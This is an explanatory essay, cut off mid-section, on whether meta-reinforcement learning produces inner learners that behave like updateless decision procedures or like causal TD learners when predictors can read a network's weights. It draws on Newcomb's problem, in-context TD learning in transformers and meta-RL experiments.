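# Does meta-training select updateless decision procedures inside a network?

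## Background: two levels of learning, a predictor, and two arguments

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a neural network to learn new tasks. An outer training process adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, over many varied tasks. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network can still improve at an unfamiliar task within a few attempts because its memory holds its earlier actions and the rewards that followed. This improvement is a second learning process, which runs on the weights that the outer process shaped.

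Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, includes a family of puzzles in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. Philosophers have disagreed about these puzzles for more than fifty years. The puzzles apply unusually well to neural networks, because anyone with a copy of the weights can work out what the network will do. Two opposing arguments address what kind of learner meta-training produces when such predictors are present. According to one, training favours learners that act as if they had committed themselves in advance. According to the other, the learner inside the network will compare its options as ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do, and will forgo what it could have earned by being predictable. Both arguments use terms from decision theory and machine learning, and few readers know both fields.

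### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to another state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. A policy can be random, so that an agent following it might turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 at a certain junction.

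An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Often the sum is discounted, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1.

How does a policy improve? One approach works on the weights directly. If a network's outputs are action probabilities, a training algorithm can let the network act for a while, estimate which small change to the weights would raise the expected return fastest, and make that change. This direction of steepest improvement is the gradient. In the usual estimate of it, actions that preceded a high return become more probable and actions that preceded a low return become less so. (Whether that estimate is complete when the rewards depend on the weights themselves is a separate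 matter, and an important one.)

Temporal-difference (TD) learning takes another route. The agent keeps estimates of how much return to expect, acts on those estimates and corrects them after every step. In Q-learning, a common TD method, each estimate Q(s, a) belongs to a pair of a state and an action, and the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate. Say the current estimate for an action is 4. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The old estimate was too low by 2.4, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error, so the new estimate is 4.24. Nothing in this calculation has to wait for the episode to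 end, because the estimate for the next state stands in for all the rewards still to come.

### Training a network to learn

An algorithm such as Q-learning turns experience into a policy. People normally write such algorithms by hand. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines meta-reinforcement learning as using a training process to learn all or part of such an algorithm from data. It gives the example of a robot cook. Training the robot from scratch in every new kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, so its designers train it in many different kitchens until it is good at finding its way around new ones.

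The training process that changes the weights is the outer loop. The procedure that the network runs with those weights fixed, using past observations, actions and rewards to improve its behaviour, is the inner learner. A lifetime is a run of several episodes on one task that share one context, so that what happened in the first episode is still available in the last. The outer loop draws a task, lets the inner learner live through a lifetime on it, adds up the reward and adjusts the weights. Beck and colleagues write the objective as

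J(θ) = E_task E_lifetime [ Σ G(τ) ],

where θ stands for the weights, τ for an episode and G(τ) for its return. The sum can run over all the episodes of the lifetime, or it can leave out the first few, which gives the learner a period of free exploration. They also point out that the inner learner and the policies it produces can together count as a single policy, one whose input is the entire history so far. From the outer loop's side there is then no sharp line between how the network learns and how it acts.

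The best-known early version implements the inner learner in the activity of a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) kept this state across the episodes of a lifetime, reset it between lifetimes, and trained the network to maximize total reward over each lifetime. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call this system the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners.

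Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested the same idea on a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines that each pay out with an unknown probability. The probabilities stayed constant for the 100 pulls in each lifetime and changed between lifetimes. After 20,000 lifetimes of training, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new pairs of machines. Averaged over the five best of 100 training configurations, the network lost less reward to wrong pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-written algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers stopped feeding the network its past rewards, performance dropped to chance, which is good evidence that the improvement within a lifetime came from learning and not from a fixed habit that happened to suit the machines.

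What kind of algorithm does the outer loop produce? Wang and colleagues stress that it can differ from the outer one "in arbitrary ways", and that it adapts to whatever structure the training tasks have in common. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, supply a striking case. Their outer loop was a standard algorithm with no built-in notion of cause. Their tasks gave a network a few steps in which to gather information about a set of linked variables, and then a quiz that asked which variable would have the highest value after an outside intervention on one of them. A random answer earned −1.25 on average, and a network that merely avoided the altered variable could earn 0. To do consistently better it had to work out what caused what, and the trained network could do so on causal structures that it had never met. (Reasoning about causes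 among variables in the world is a different thing from reasoning about one's own policy as a cause, so the experiment leaves the behaviour of such a network towards a predictor open.)

The outer loop does not always find the best procedure that a network could run. In the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues, the inner learner collected 6.7 units of reward over ten pulls with five arms, compared with 6.6 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the index. When the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index directly, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore run a better procedure than the one that reinforcement learning in the outer loop had found.

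Language models now receive the same kind of training, with the text of earlier attempts as the memory. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, gave models three attempts at each task and rewarded them for the number of successes. After training on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, a 14-billion-parameter open model performed as well on two unfamiliar games as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. Their outer loop compares complete lifetimes on the same task, without value estimates, and credits every action in a lifetime with the difference between that lifetime's score and the group average. If four lifetimes end with 3, 1, 0 and 0 successes, the average is 1, and every action in the best one receives a credit of +2, including the clumsy early moves that revealed useful information. *Meta-RL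 Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a finer-grained scheme, in which the return credited to an action includes rewards from later episodes, with a separate discount factor between episodes.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

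The argument for taking both boxes is that they are already on the table, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque one contains. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave as millionaires, and people who take both rarely do. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, notes that decades of debate over such problems have produced no consensus. He attributes this partly to authors claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Meta-training at least removes that difficulty, because the outer loop uses an explicit measure of performance, the return.

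*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) brings the problem into reinforcement learning by defining what can be called a Newcomb-like decision process. In an ordinary decision process, rewards and next states depend on the current state and the action taken. In a Newcomb-like one, they may also depend on the agent's policy. For example, if other drivers learn that a certain make of self-driving car never takes risks, they cut in front of it more often, and driving carefully then takes longer than it would for a car with no reputation. The other drivers are responding to the car's policy, before the car has done anything that day.

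Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state, two actions and small round payoffs. Let *p* be the probability with which the policy one-boxes. The predictor knows the policy and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One-boxing then pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing pays 15 or 5. On average one-boxing pays 10*p* and two-boxing pays 5 + 10*p*. The policy as a whole earns

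*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average pay for one-boxing | Average pay for two-boxing | Average earnings of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The rows and the last column of the table show the conflict in Newcomb's problem. Within any row, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. But in the last column, earnings rise with the probability of one-boxing, so the best policy is to always one-box. This policy is ex ante optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return when judged before anything has happened and with its effect on the predictor included.

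Most philosophers describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent that version. They prefer a predictor that knows only the probabilities, because an AI system can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can know the distribution it draws from. Which policy is better also depends on the predictor's accuracy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor that reads the policy with accuracy α, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. Switching from never one-boxing to always one-boxing then raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 2α − 1. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, one-boxing is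 the better policy once α exceeds 0.55. With the payoffs in the table, where one-boxing gives up 5, the threshold is 0.75.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write this as maximising E[U | do(D = d)], the expected utility if an outside intervention set the decision D to d without changing anything the decision does not cause. The prediction came before the decision, so the intervention does not change it. If the box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 10*q* and two-boxing 5 + 10*q*. Two-boxing yields 5 more for every *q*, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

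Evidential decision theory evaluates an action d by E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that the agent has chosen d. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing, so the expected utilities are 9.9 and 5 + 0.1 = 5.1. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. If the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions, an agent that already knows its own *p* learns nothing more about the box from seeing which action its random draw produced. Evidential reasoning then recommends one-boxing only if the agent is unsure of its own policy or applies the reasoning to the choice of a policy.

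An agent using updateless decision theory works out which policy would have been best in advance and follows it, even when something it has since observed makes another act look better. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million already knows what the box holds, so causal and evidential reasoners alike take both boxes. Because the predictor foresees this, they rarely see the million. With a 99% accurate predictor and the original dollar amounts, they average about $11,000, whereas an agent bound in advance to leave the thousand whenever the large box is full averages $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't have to actually bind itself, because it does equally well if it simply behaves as it would have wished to bind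 itself to behave. They take the term "updateless" from a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presented choosing policies instead of single acts as a recent insight into decision theory. In the original problem, the large box is opaque and the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so one-boxing is compatible with both evidential and updateless reasoning.

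### The two arguments

A network's weights fully specify its policy, so a predictor with access to them can forecast the network's behaviour in any given context. With such a predictor, Newcomb's problem could occur during meta-training. The numbered arguments here about what would follow are reconstructed from several literatures and do not follow any single author's text.

The selection argument has four premises.

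1. The outer loop scores whole inner procedures by the returns they earn.
2. Where predictors read the weights, the return depends on the procedure itself as well as on the actions it happens to take.
3. Procedures that keep to the act that pays when predicted then earn more than procedures that reconsider at each choice.
4. Training can find such procedures.

If all four hold, meta-training with weight-reading predictors should tend to produce inner learners that behave as if committed in advance.

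The premise about scoring restates the objective that Duan and colleagues and most later researchers have used. The premise that reward depends on the procedure is modeled by the Newcomb-like decision process, in which the reward function depends on the policy itself. The third premise follows from the payoffs by arithmetic. In a lifetime of ten episodes of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that computes the learner's current *p* before each episode, a learner that always one-boxes earns 100. A learner that begins at *p* = 0.5, tries both options for two episodes and then settles on two-boxing earns 7.5 + 7.5 + 8 × 5 = 55. An outer loop that compared total rewards over whole lifetimes would therefore favor the first learner.

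Support for the claim that training can find committed procedures is more indirect. Dasgupta and colleagues found that an inner learner may have abilities that the outer algorithm lacks. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems usually let the learner assign values directly to policies, and such learners generally converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. An outer loop that scores entire procedures looks similar to these learners. Oesterheld (2019) studies a related split between levels, in which an agent seeks a high score from an overseer. The agent picks its actions using one decision theory, the overseer calculates their expected value using its own, and Oesterheld works out when each theory describes the agent's behaviour.

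The inheritance argument is shorter.

1. Meta-training tends to install inner learners that work like TD learning.
2. TD learning compares actions with the policy held fixed, and with it everything that depends on the policy, the prediction included.
3. Such learners therefore two-box.

The argument's first premise relies on studies of what networks compute in the forward pass, the single sweep from input to output during which the weights do not change. The premise about comparison is that TD learning works in a way that can be called causal. A TD learner estimates a value for each action. While the policy stays at some *p*, the estimate for one-boxing approaches 10*p* and the estimate for two-boxing approaches 5 + 10*p*, which are the two numbers a causal decision theorist would compare. The conclusion draws on a general result by Bell and colleagues, who proved that learners of this type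 can settle only on ratifiable policies, which use only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that is ratifiable in the strict sense is always to two-box.

Within the same ten-episode lifetime, however, a learner of this kind shifts towards two-boxing, because at *p* = 0.5 its experience suggests an average of 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. As the predictor adjusts to this shift, both averages fall, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. Once *p* reaches 0, the learner earns 5 per episode when it could have earned 10, and occasionally trying one-boxing earns nothing because the box is now empty.

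## What learning procedures networks acquire in the forward pass

The inheritance argument starts from the empirical premise that meta-training tends to produce inner learners that work like TD learning. The best evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents its input as a grid of numbers, with one column per item, and passes the grid through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every column draw on the others. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a stack can carry out TD learning, with one update per layer, and found that training can produce the weights that do it.

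### One TD update per layer

The task in their study is policy evaluation. A fixed policy generates a run of states and rewards, and the network has to estimate the value of some state, the return to expect from there onwards. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), a short list of numbers that describes it. The estimate takes the form w·φ(s), where w is a list of coefficients that TD learning improves by repeated correction. With n observed transitions, one correction in the batch version of TD(0), the basic TD method, is

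w ← w + (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ), where δᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φ(sᵢ₊₁) − w·φ(sᵢ).

The quantity δᵢ is the TD error, the gap between the target and the old estimate. (In the earlier Q-learning example it was 2.4.)

The network receives its context as a prompt matrix. Each column holds one observed transition, except the last, which holds the state whose value the network must estimate.

| | First transition | Second transition | … | Last transition | Query |
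|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | φ(s₀) | φ(s₁) | … | φ(sₙ₋₁) | φ(s) |
| Discounted features of the next state | γφ(s₁) | γφ(s₂) | … | γφ(sₙ) | 0 |
| Reward | r₁ | r₂ | … | rₙ | 0 |

Wang, Blaser and colleagues use linear attention, a simplification that leaves out the normalising function (the softmax) of standard attention. If Z is the current matrix, a layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z).

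Here P and Q are the trainable weights. Q sets how strongly each column draws on each other column, P sets what passes between them, and the fixed mask M stops the query column from influencing the rest. In the paper's construction, P is zero except for a 1 in the bottom right corner, so only the bottom row of Z changes. Q has two non-zero blocks, chosen so that column j draws on column i with strength α φ(sᵢ)·(γφ(sⱼ₊₁) − φ(sⱼ)).

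This amounts to TD learning because each layer changes the bottom row as a TD update to w would. Before the first layer w is zero, so every value estimate is zero and the TD errors are the rewards, which are already in the bottom row. If the bottom row holds the current TD errors when the matrix enters any later layer, a TD update would change w by Δw = (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ) and so shift the error of transition j by Δw·(γφ(sⱼ₊₁) − φ(sⱼ)). Attention adds exactly this amount to the bottom of column j, so the matrix leaves the layer with the updated errors. In the query column, where the middle block is zero, the layer adds −Δw·φ(s), so the bottom entry is always minus the estimated value of the query state. The matrix thus contains the effects of w but not w itself. The network flips the sign of the query entry and outputs the result. After L layers, the output equals the estimate that L batch TD(0)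 updates would give starting from w = 0, which is the paper's first theorem.

In an example with two states, A has features (1, 0) and B has features (0, 1), so w lists the two value estimates. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The context is a run that goes from A to B with reward 1, then back to A with reward 2. In the first layer, a query about A draws on the A-to-B column with strength −1 and on the B-to-A column with strength 0. The query's bottom entry becomes −½ × 1 = −0.5, and the output is 0.5.

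| Layers completed | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 1.406 | 2.063 |

If the run kept alternating like this forever, the true values would be 2.67 and 3.33, and more layers would move the estimates towards them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested a network with 15 layers and one fixed set of weights, and found that its average error over 300 random tasks fell as the context grew.

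### Whether training finds these weights

Such a construction shows only what a transformer can do. To see what training does, the same researchers treated the transformer as an ordinary value estimator and trained it with TD learning on many tasks. This outer loop adjusts P and Q by comparing the network's outputs for successive states, just as it would adjust the weights of any other network. The question is whether a second TD procedure then runs inside the forward pass.

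The tasks were random variants of Boyan's chain, a small standard test environment, each with its own starting distribution, transition probabilities, rewards and features. The network had three layers that shared one P and one Q. Each state had four features, so both matrices were nine by nine, and training could change every entry. After 4,000 tasks, the learned matrices, averaged over 30 random seeds, closely matched the TD construction up to a scaling factor. The corner entry of P had grown and the two blocks of Q had taken the predicted form, while the remaining entries stayed near zero.

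The transformer could have implemented the residual gradient method instead of TD if two more blocks of Q were non-zero. This method also accounts for the fact that changing w changes the target, and replaces φ(sᵢ) in the update with φ(sᵢ) − γφ(sᵢ₊₁). Training still produced TD, which researchers have generally found usually works better than this simple form of the residual gradient. The outer loop appears to have selected the more effective of two procedures that the transformer could implement.

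In-context TD did not emerge when the features were the same in every task, or when the starting distribution and transition probabilities were. Training a network with TD is therefore not enough to make it run TD in its forward pass, and the variety of tasks matters a good deal. Presumably, when tasks share these properties, the network can store part of the answer in its weights, so a general method helps less.

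The accompanying theorem is much weaker than the experiment. It identifies an invariant set, a family of weights that training never leaves once it has entered. The proof assumes that the features are independent of the rest of the task and that their distribution stays the same when coordinates swap places or change sign. It covers only a single layer and updates averaged over all tasks and samples. Whether training ever reaches the set remains unproved, and only some of the weights in it implement TD. Because the theorem covers only one layer, it also leaves out the distinctive feature of TD learning, which is using one estimate to correct another. The first TD update starts from w = 0, where the estimated value of the next state is zero, so it only adds up rewards weighted by the similarity of states.

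The study covers only value estimation, which matters more for the inheritance argument. The policy is fixed, the network outputs a value estimate and never chooses an action, and no predictor reads its weights. Researchers in this field call the training "reinforcement pretraining", but the outer loop scores the network on the accuracy of its estimates, not on the return, which is the objective in the selection argument.

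*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) varied the outer training algorithm to test whether the inner TD procedure simply copied the outer one. It trained some networks with TD and others with the Monte Carlo method, which uses the full return as the target. Each network applied the same layer 30 times and trained on 20,000 tasks. Over 20 trials, both methods led to the same in-context TD weights. This makes in-context TD look more robust, since it does not depend on one training algorithm. "Inheritance" is also a slightly misleading name here, because the inner procedure seems to come from the problem of estimating values from transitions rather than from the training algorithm.

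Wang, Chandra and Zhang also proved that, for both outer loops, the TD weights globally minimise the training loss in the limit of infinitely many layers. The prompt in the proof lists every state with the expected features of its successor, which a real agent would rarely know. The loss approaches zero because the prediction error shrinks in proportion to γ^L, where L is the number of layers. With γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, the error bound is about 4% of its initial value. Any other procedure whose predictions became exact fast enough could reach the same minimum, so Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe the TD weights as one of possibly several minimisers.

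Two papers from 2026 remove some of the simplifications, though both study only value estimation. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen et al., 2026) restores the softmax and shows that the layers can then run a weighted form of TD, in which a state's estimate responds to the TD errors of similar states. The convergence proof requires each state to place most of its attention on its own transitions (more than 95% when γ is 0.9). *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra et al., 2026) studies a one-layer network that writes out intermediate results and reads them back, as language models do when they reason in text. Each written step can perform one TD update, and the error falls geometrically to a floor that depends on context length. Training on 5,000 tasks again produced weights close to the construction.

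### Inner learners trained on return

The outer loop trained the recurrent networks of the previous section on the rewards they earned. Their weights are harder to interpret than those of a small linear transformer, so the evidence about their inner procedures comes mostly from behaviour.

Duan and colleagues tested their networks on slot machines and on random decision processes with ten states and five actions. On the decision processes, the network collected 156.2 units of reward in lifetimes of ten episodes, against 150.2 for the best hand-written algorithm. In lifetimes of 100 episodes, it collected 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best competitor. They think the network did better in short lifetimes because it started exploiting sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a process, and an inner learner trained on exactly that horizon can adapt to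 the shortage of data. The network probably fell behind in the longer lifetimes because they posed a harder problem for the outer loop.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues designed several tasks to show the difference between the two levels of learning. In one, an agent had five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one hidden target arm gave 5. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm was the target. On the first pull, the expected reward was 0.55 for the informative arm and 1.4 for every other arm, so an agent that considered only the next reward would avoid the informative arm. The trained network pulled it first and then received 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Training had produced an inner procedure that accepted a sure loss on the first pull to earn more over all five.

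Another of their experiments bears on whether such a procedure is TD learning. The reward probabilities of two arms drifted, slowly in some lifetimes and quickly in others. The researchers compared the network with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. TD learning reduces to this rule when there is no next state. The network lost less reward than the rule did, even when the rule used its best fixed learning rate. The researchers then fitted versions of the rule to the network's choices. The fit improved when the learning rate could differ between calm and volatile periods, and the fitted rate was higher in volatile ones. It improved again when they allowed for occasional choices unrelated to estimated value. The researchers concluded that the network's algorithm was probably not exactly Rescorla–Wagner. Error correction with a learning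 rate that the network adjusts describes a good part of its behaviour.

The best-known result in the paper comes from the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. A model-free learner stores the values of actions from experience, while a model-based learner works out where each action leads and plans accordingly. The first action leads to one of two states with probability 0.75 and to the other with probability 0.25, and the second action has these odds reversed. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes the first action, lands in the less likely state and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats the action because it preceded a reward. A model-based learner switches, because the other action is more likely to lead back to that state.

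The trained network switched, although the outer loop was a model-free algorithm. By the usual standard in neuroscience, model-free training had produced a model-based inner learner. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out that this behavior has other possible interpretations, so it is better evidence that the inner and outer learning procedures differ than that the network plans in any strong sense.

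There is also a theoretical reason to expect training on return to produce something other than TD. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that the outer loop draws a task at random, hides its identity and averages the loss over many draws. Among all the training runs that begin with a particular history, each task occurs in proportion to its probability given that history, which is the probability Bayes' rule would assign to it. The response with the lowest average loss is therefore the one a Bayesian reasoner would give, and a network can learn it without anyone programming Bayes' rule. For a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2). When Ortega, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells to predict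 such tosses, its internal states formed a lattice much like the one that counts of heads and tails would form.

Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train agents that act. If an expert who knows each task supplies the target actions, the network becomes a Thompson sampler, which picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true. If the target is reward, a network that fully optimises the objective becomes Bayes-optimal, so it also values information by how much it helps earn later rewards. Their algorithm for the reward case trains the network's action values on a squared TD error, so the outer loop is a TD method, while the intended inner learner is Bayesian.

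Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits with known optimal solutions. They trained the bandit agents to maximise return, using a policy-gradient method and lifetimes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. To compare internal computations, they fitted a mapping from the optimal agent's internal states (for a simple bandit, the numbers of successes and failures on each arm) to the network's states, and another in the opposite direction. The translated states mostly led to outputs similar to those of the original states. The closeness of the match between the states themselves is less informative. Untrained networks often scored about as well on that measure, perhaps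 because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its past inputs.

A TD learner may form much the same estimate for an arm that won two of three pulls as for one that won 200 of 300. A Bayes-optimal bandit player also tracks how much less certain the first estimate is, and may try that arm for that reason. The results of Mikulik and colleagues therefore count against the premise that meta-training generally installs TD learners, at least on small tasks that a network can master completely. They support the selection argument only in part, because the environments in this theory respond to the agent's observations and actions, never to its policy. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover a predictor that reads the agent's weights.

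### Imitation, control and language models

A third kind of training produces inner learners by imitation. In algorithm distillation, researchers run a known reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, record its progress from start to finish, and train a network to predict each next action from everything before it. The network then improves within its context because the recorded algorithm did. Wang, Chandra and Zhang observe that this resemblance is hardly surprising. The outer loop scores how closely the network matches the recording, so a procedure that would earn more reward but acts differently counts as a mistake. Adding reward to the objective can change the result. Wang, Chandra and Zhang cite 2025 work by Tarasov and colleagues, who trained a distilled network with a reinforcement learning objective and reported an improvement of about 30%.

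The newest theoretical work has moved from estimating values to control, the problem of finding good actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a single linear-attention block can perform an update of SARSA, a TD method whose target uses the action the agent takes next, or of an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. The prompt contains the current coefficients and recent experience, and the block outputs new coefficients. In the SARSA version, a rule outside the transformer uses the new coefficients to choose actions, mostly by picking the one with the highest estimate. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained networks closely tracked the algorithms and approached the best achievable returns.

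Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, extended the approach to Q-learning. The difficult part is the maximum over next actions in the Q-learning target. Their first layer uses softmax attention to average the candidate actions' estimates, giving most of the weight to the high ones, and a second layer makes the correction. A temperature τ controls how closely the average approaches a true maximum. The worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ multiplies it by 32.

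Both papers prove that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them. But in both, the loss is the distance between the network's output and the update that SARSA, the actor-critic method or a softened Q-learning would have made. The network is therefore given the algorithm's answer at every step, and the return is not part of the loss. These results show that transformers can implement TD-style control procedures and that gradient descent can recover them from examples. They are not evidence that an outer loop trained on reward would select those procedures. In 2025 Wang, Chandra and Zhang left the question of how in-context control emerges from reinforcement pretraining to future work, and the 2026 papers have approached it by training networks to imitate known algorithms.

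Some transformers trained to maximise return act in complex environments. Amago, a system from 2024, performs competitively on hard robotics benchmarks. But the proofs about in-context TD do not cover such agents, and it would be rash to infer what they compute from a three-layer value estimator. Both arguments need an inner learner that chooses actions and arose from training on return. The evidence about such learners is mainly behavioural, and it suggests that their procedures are fitted to the training tasks.

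Large language models supply some evidence on the other side. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt, and it could solve them. They then examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break the activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features closely matched TD errors. Intervening on these features changed the model's computation of TD errors and action values, so the match was more than a correlation. Llama had been trained to predict the next word of a text, without being trained to imitate a TD algorithm or scored on reward.

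More recent models also improve when a user reports a numerical reward after each attempt, according to Song and colleagues (2026), whom Xie, Chandra and colleagues cite, but improvement alone does not identify the procedure behind it. If TD-like signals are common in language models, then meta-training on return across episodes, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues did, starts from a network that already contains some components of a TD learner. A committed procedure would then have to achieve a higher return than a working alternative before the outer loop would select for it.

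## Whether TD learning is causal, and whether an inner learner inherits this

Suppose meta-training has produced an inner learner that estimates values by TD learning and chooses actions by those estimates, and that a predictor knows its policy. The inheritance argument about how the learner will behave relies on TD learning being causal. "Causal" can refer to a way of comparing actions or to a philosophical view about how agents ought to compare them, and only the first sense applies to a learning algorithm.

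### What makes a comparison causal

Let q_π(a | s) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π, in an environment that responds to π throughout. A learning procedure is causal if it ranks the actions in a state by q_π(a | s), using the same π for all of them. The ranking then holds fixed the policy and everything that depends on it, including predictions. In the version of Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5, such a procedure compares 10*p* for one-boxing with 5 + 10*p* for two-boxing, using the same *p*, the probability of one-boxing, in both. It never compares the 10 earned by always one-boxing with the 5 earned by always two-boxing, because those returns come from different policies.

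A procedure can have this property without representing causal decision theory. A Q-learner has no model of the predictor and does not represent interventions. It only averages the rewards that followed each action, and its ranking of the actions matches a causal decision theorist's because it collects the rewards for both actions under roughly the same policy.

A learner can be causal without rejecting evidential reasoning. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between causal and evidential decision theory to whether the states in a decision table must be causally or probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. If the predictor knows only *p* and the agent takes its own *p* as given, the contents of the box are independent of the act in both senses, so the two theories agree. Their shared recommendation differs from the ex ante optimal policy only because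 the agent holds *p* fixed.

Which act a learner comes to favour depends on the environment as much as on the algorithm. When the prediction tracks the act, one-boxing usually goes with a full box, and the same averaging can favour one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that SARSA learned to one-box once the prediction was accurate enough. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) left open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer may depend on the kind of predictor. In the inheritance argument, the predictor computes *p* before each trial and doesn't know which action the random draw will produce.

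### Policies on which a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomb-like decision process as one whose transition function T and reward function R take the policy π as an extra argument. Both functions have values even for actions that π never takes, so the reward for two-boxing is defined under a policy that always one-boxes, and it is 15. Most of their results also require T and R to vary continuously with the policy. They consider this realistic because a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities, but can estimate them by running the code repeatedly and counting the outcomes.

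The Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning relies on, no longer holds in such a process. In an ordinary decision process, the best policy's value in a state equals its highest action value there. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is worth 10 but its highest action value is 15, so an algorithm that looks for a policy satisfying the equation will not select the best one.

Bell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ratifiable policy:

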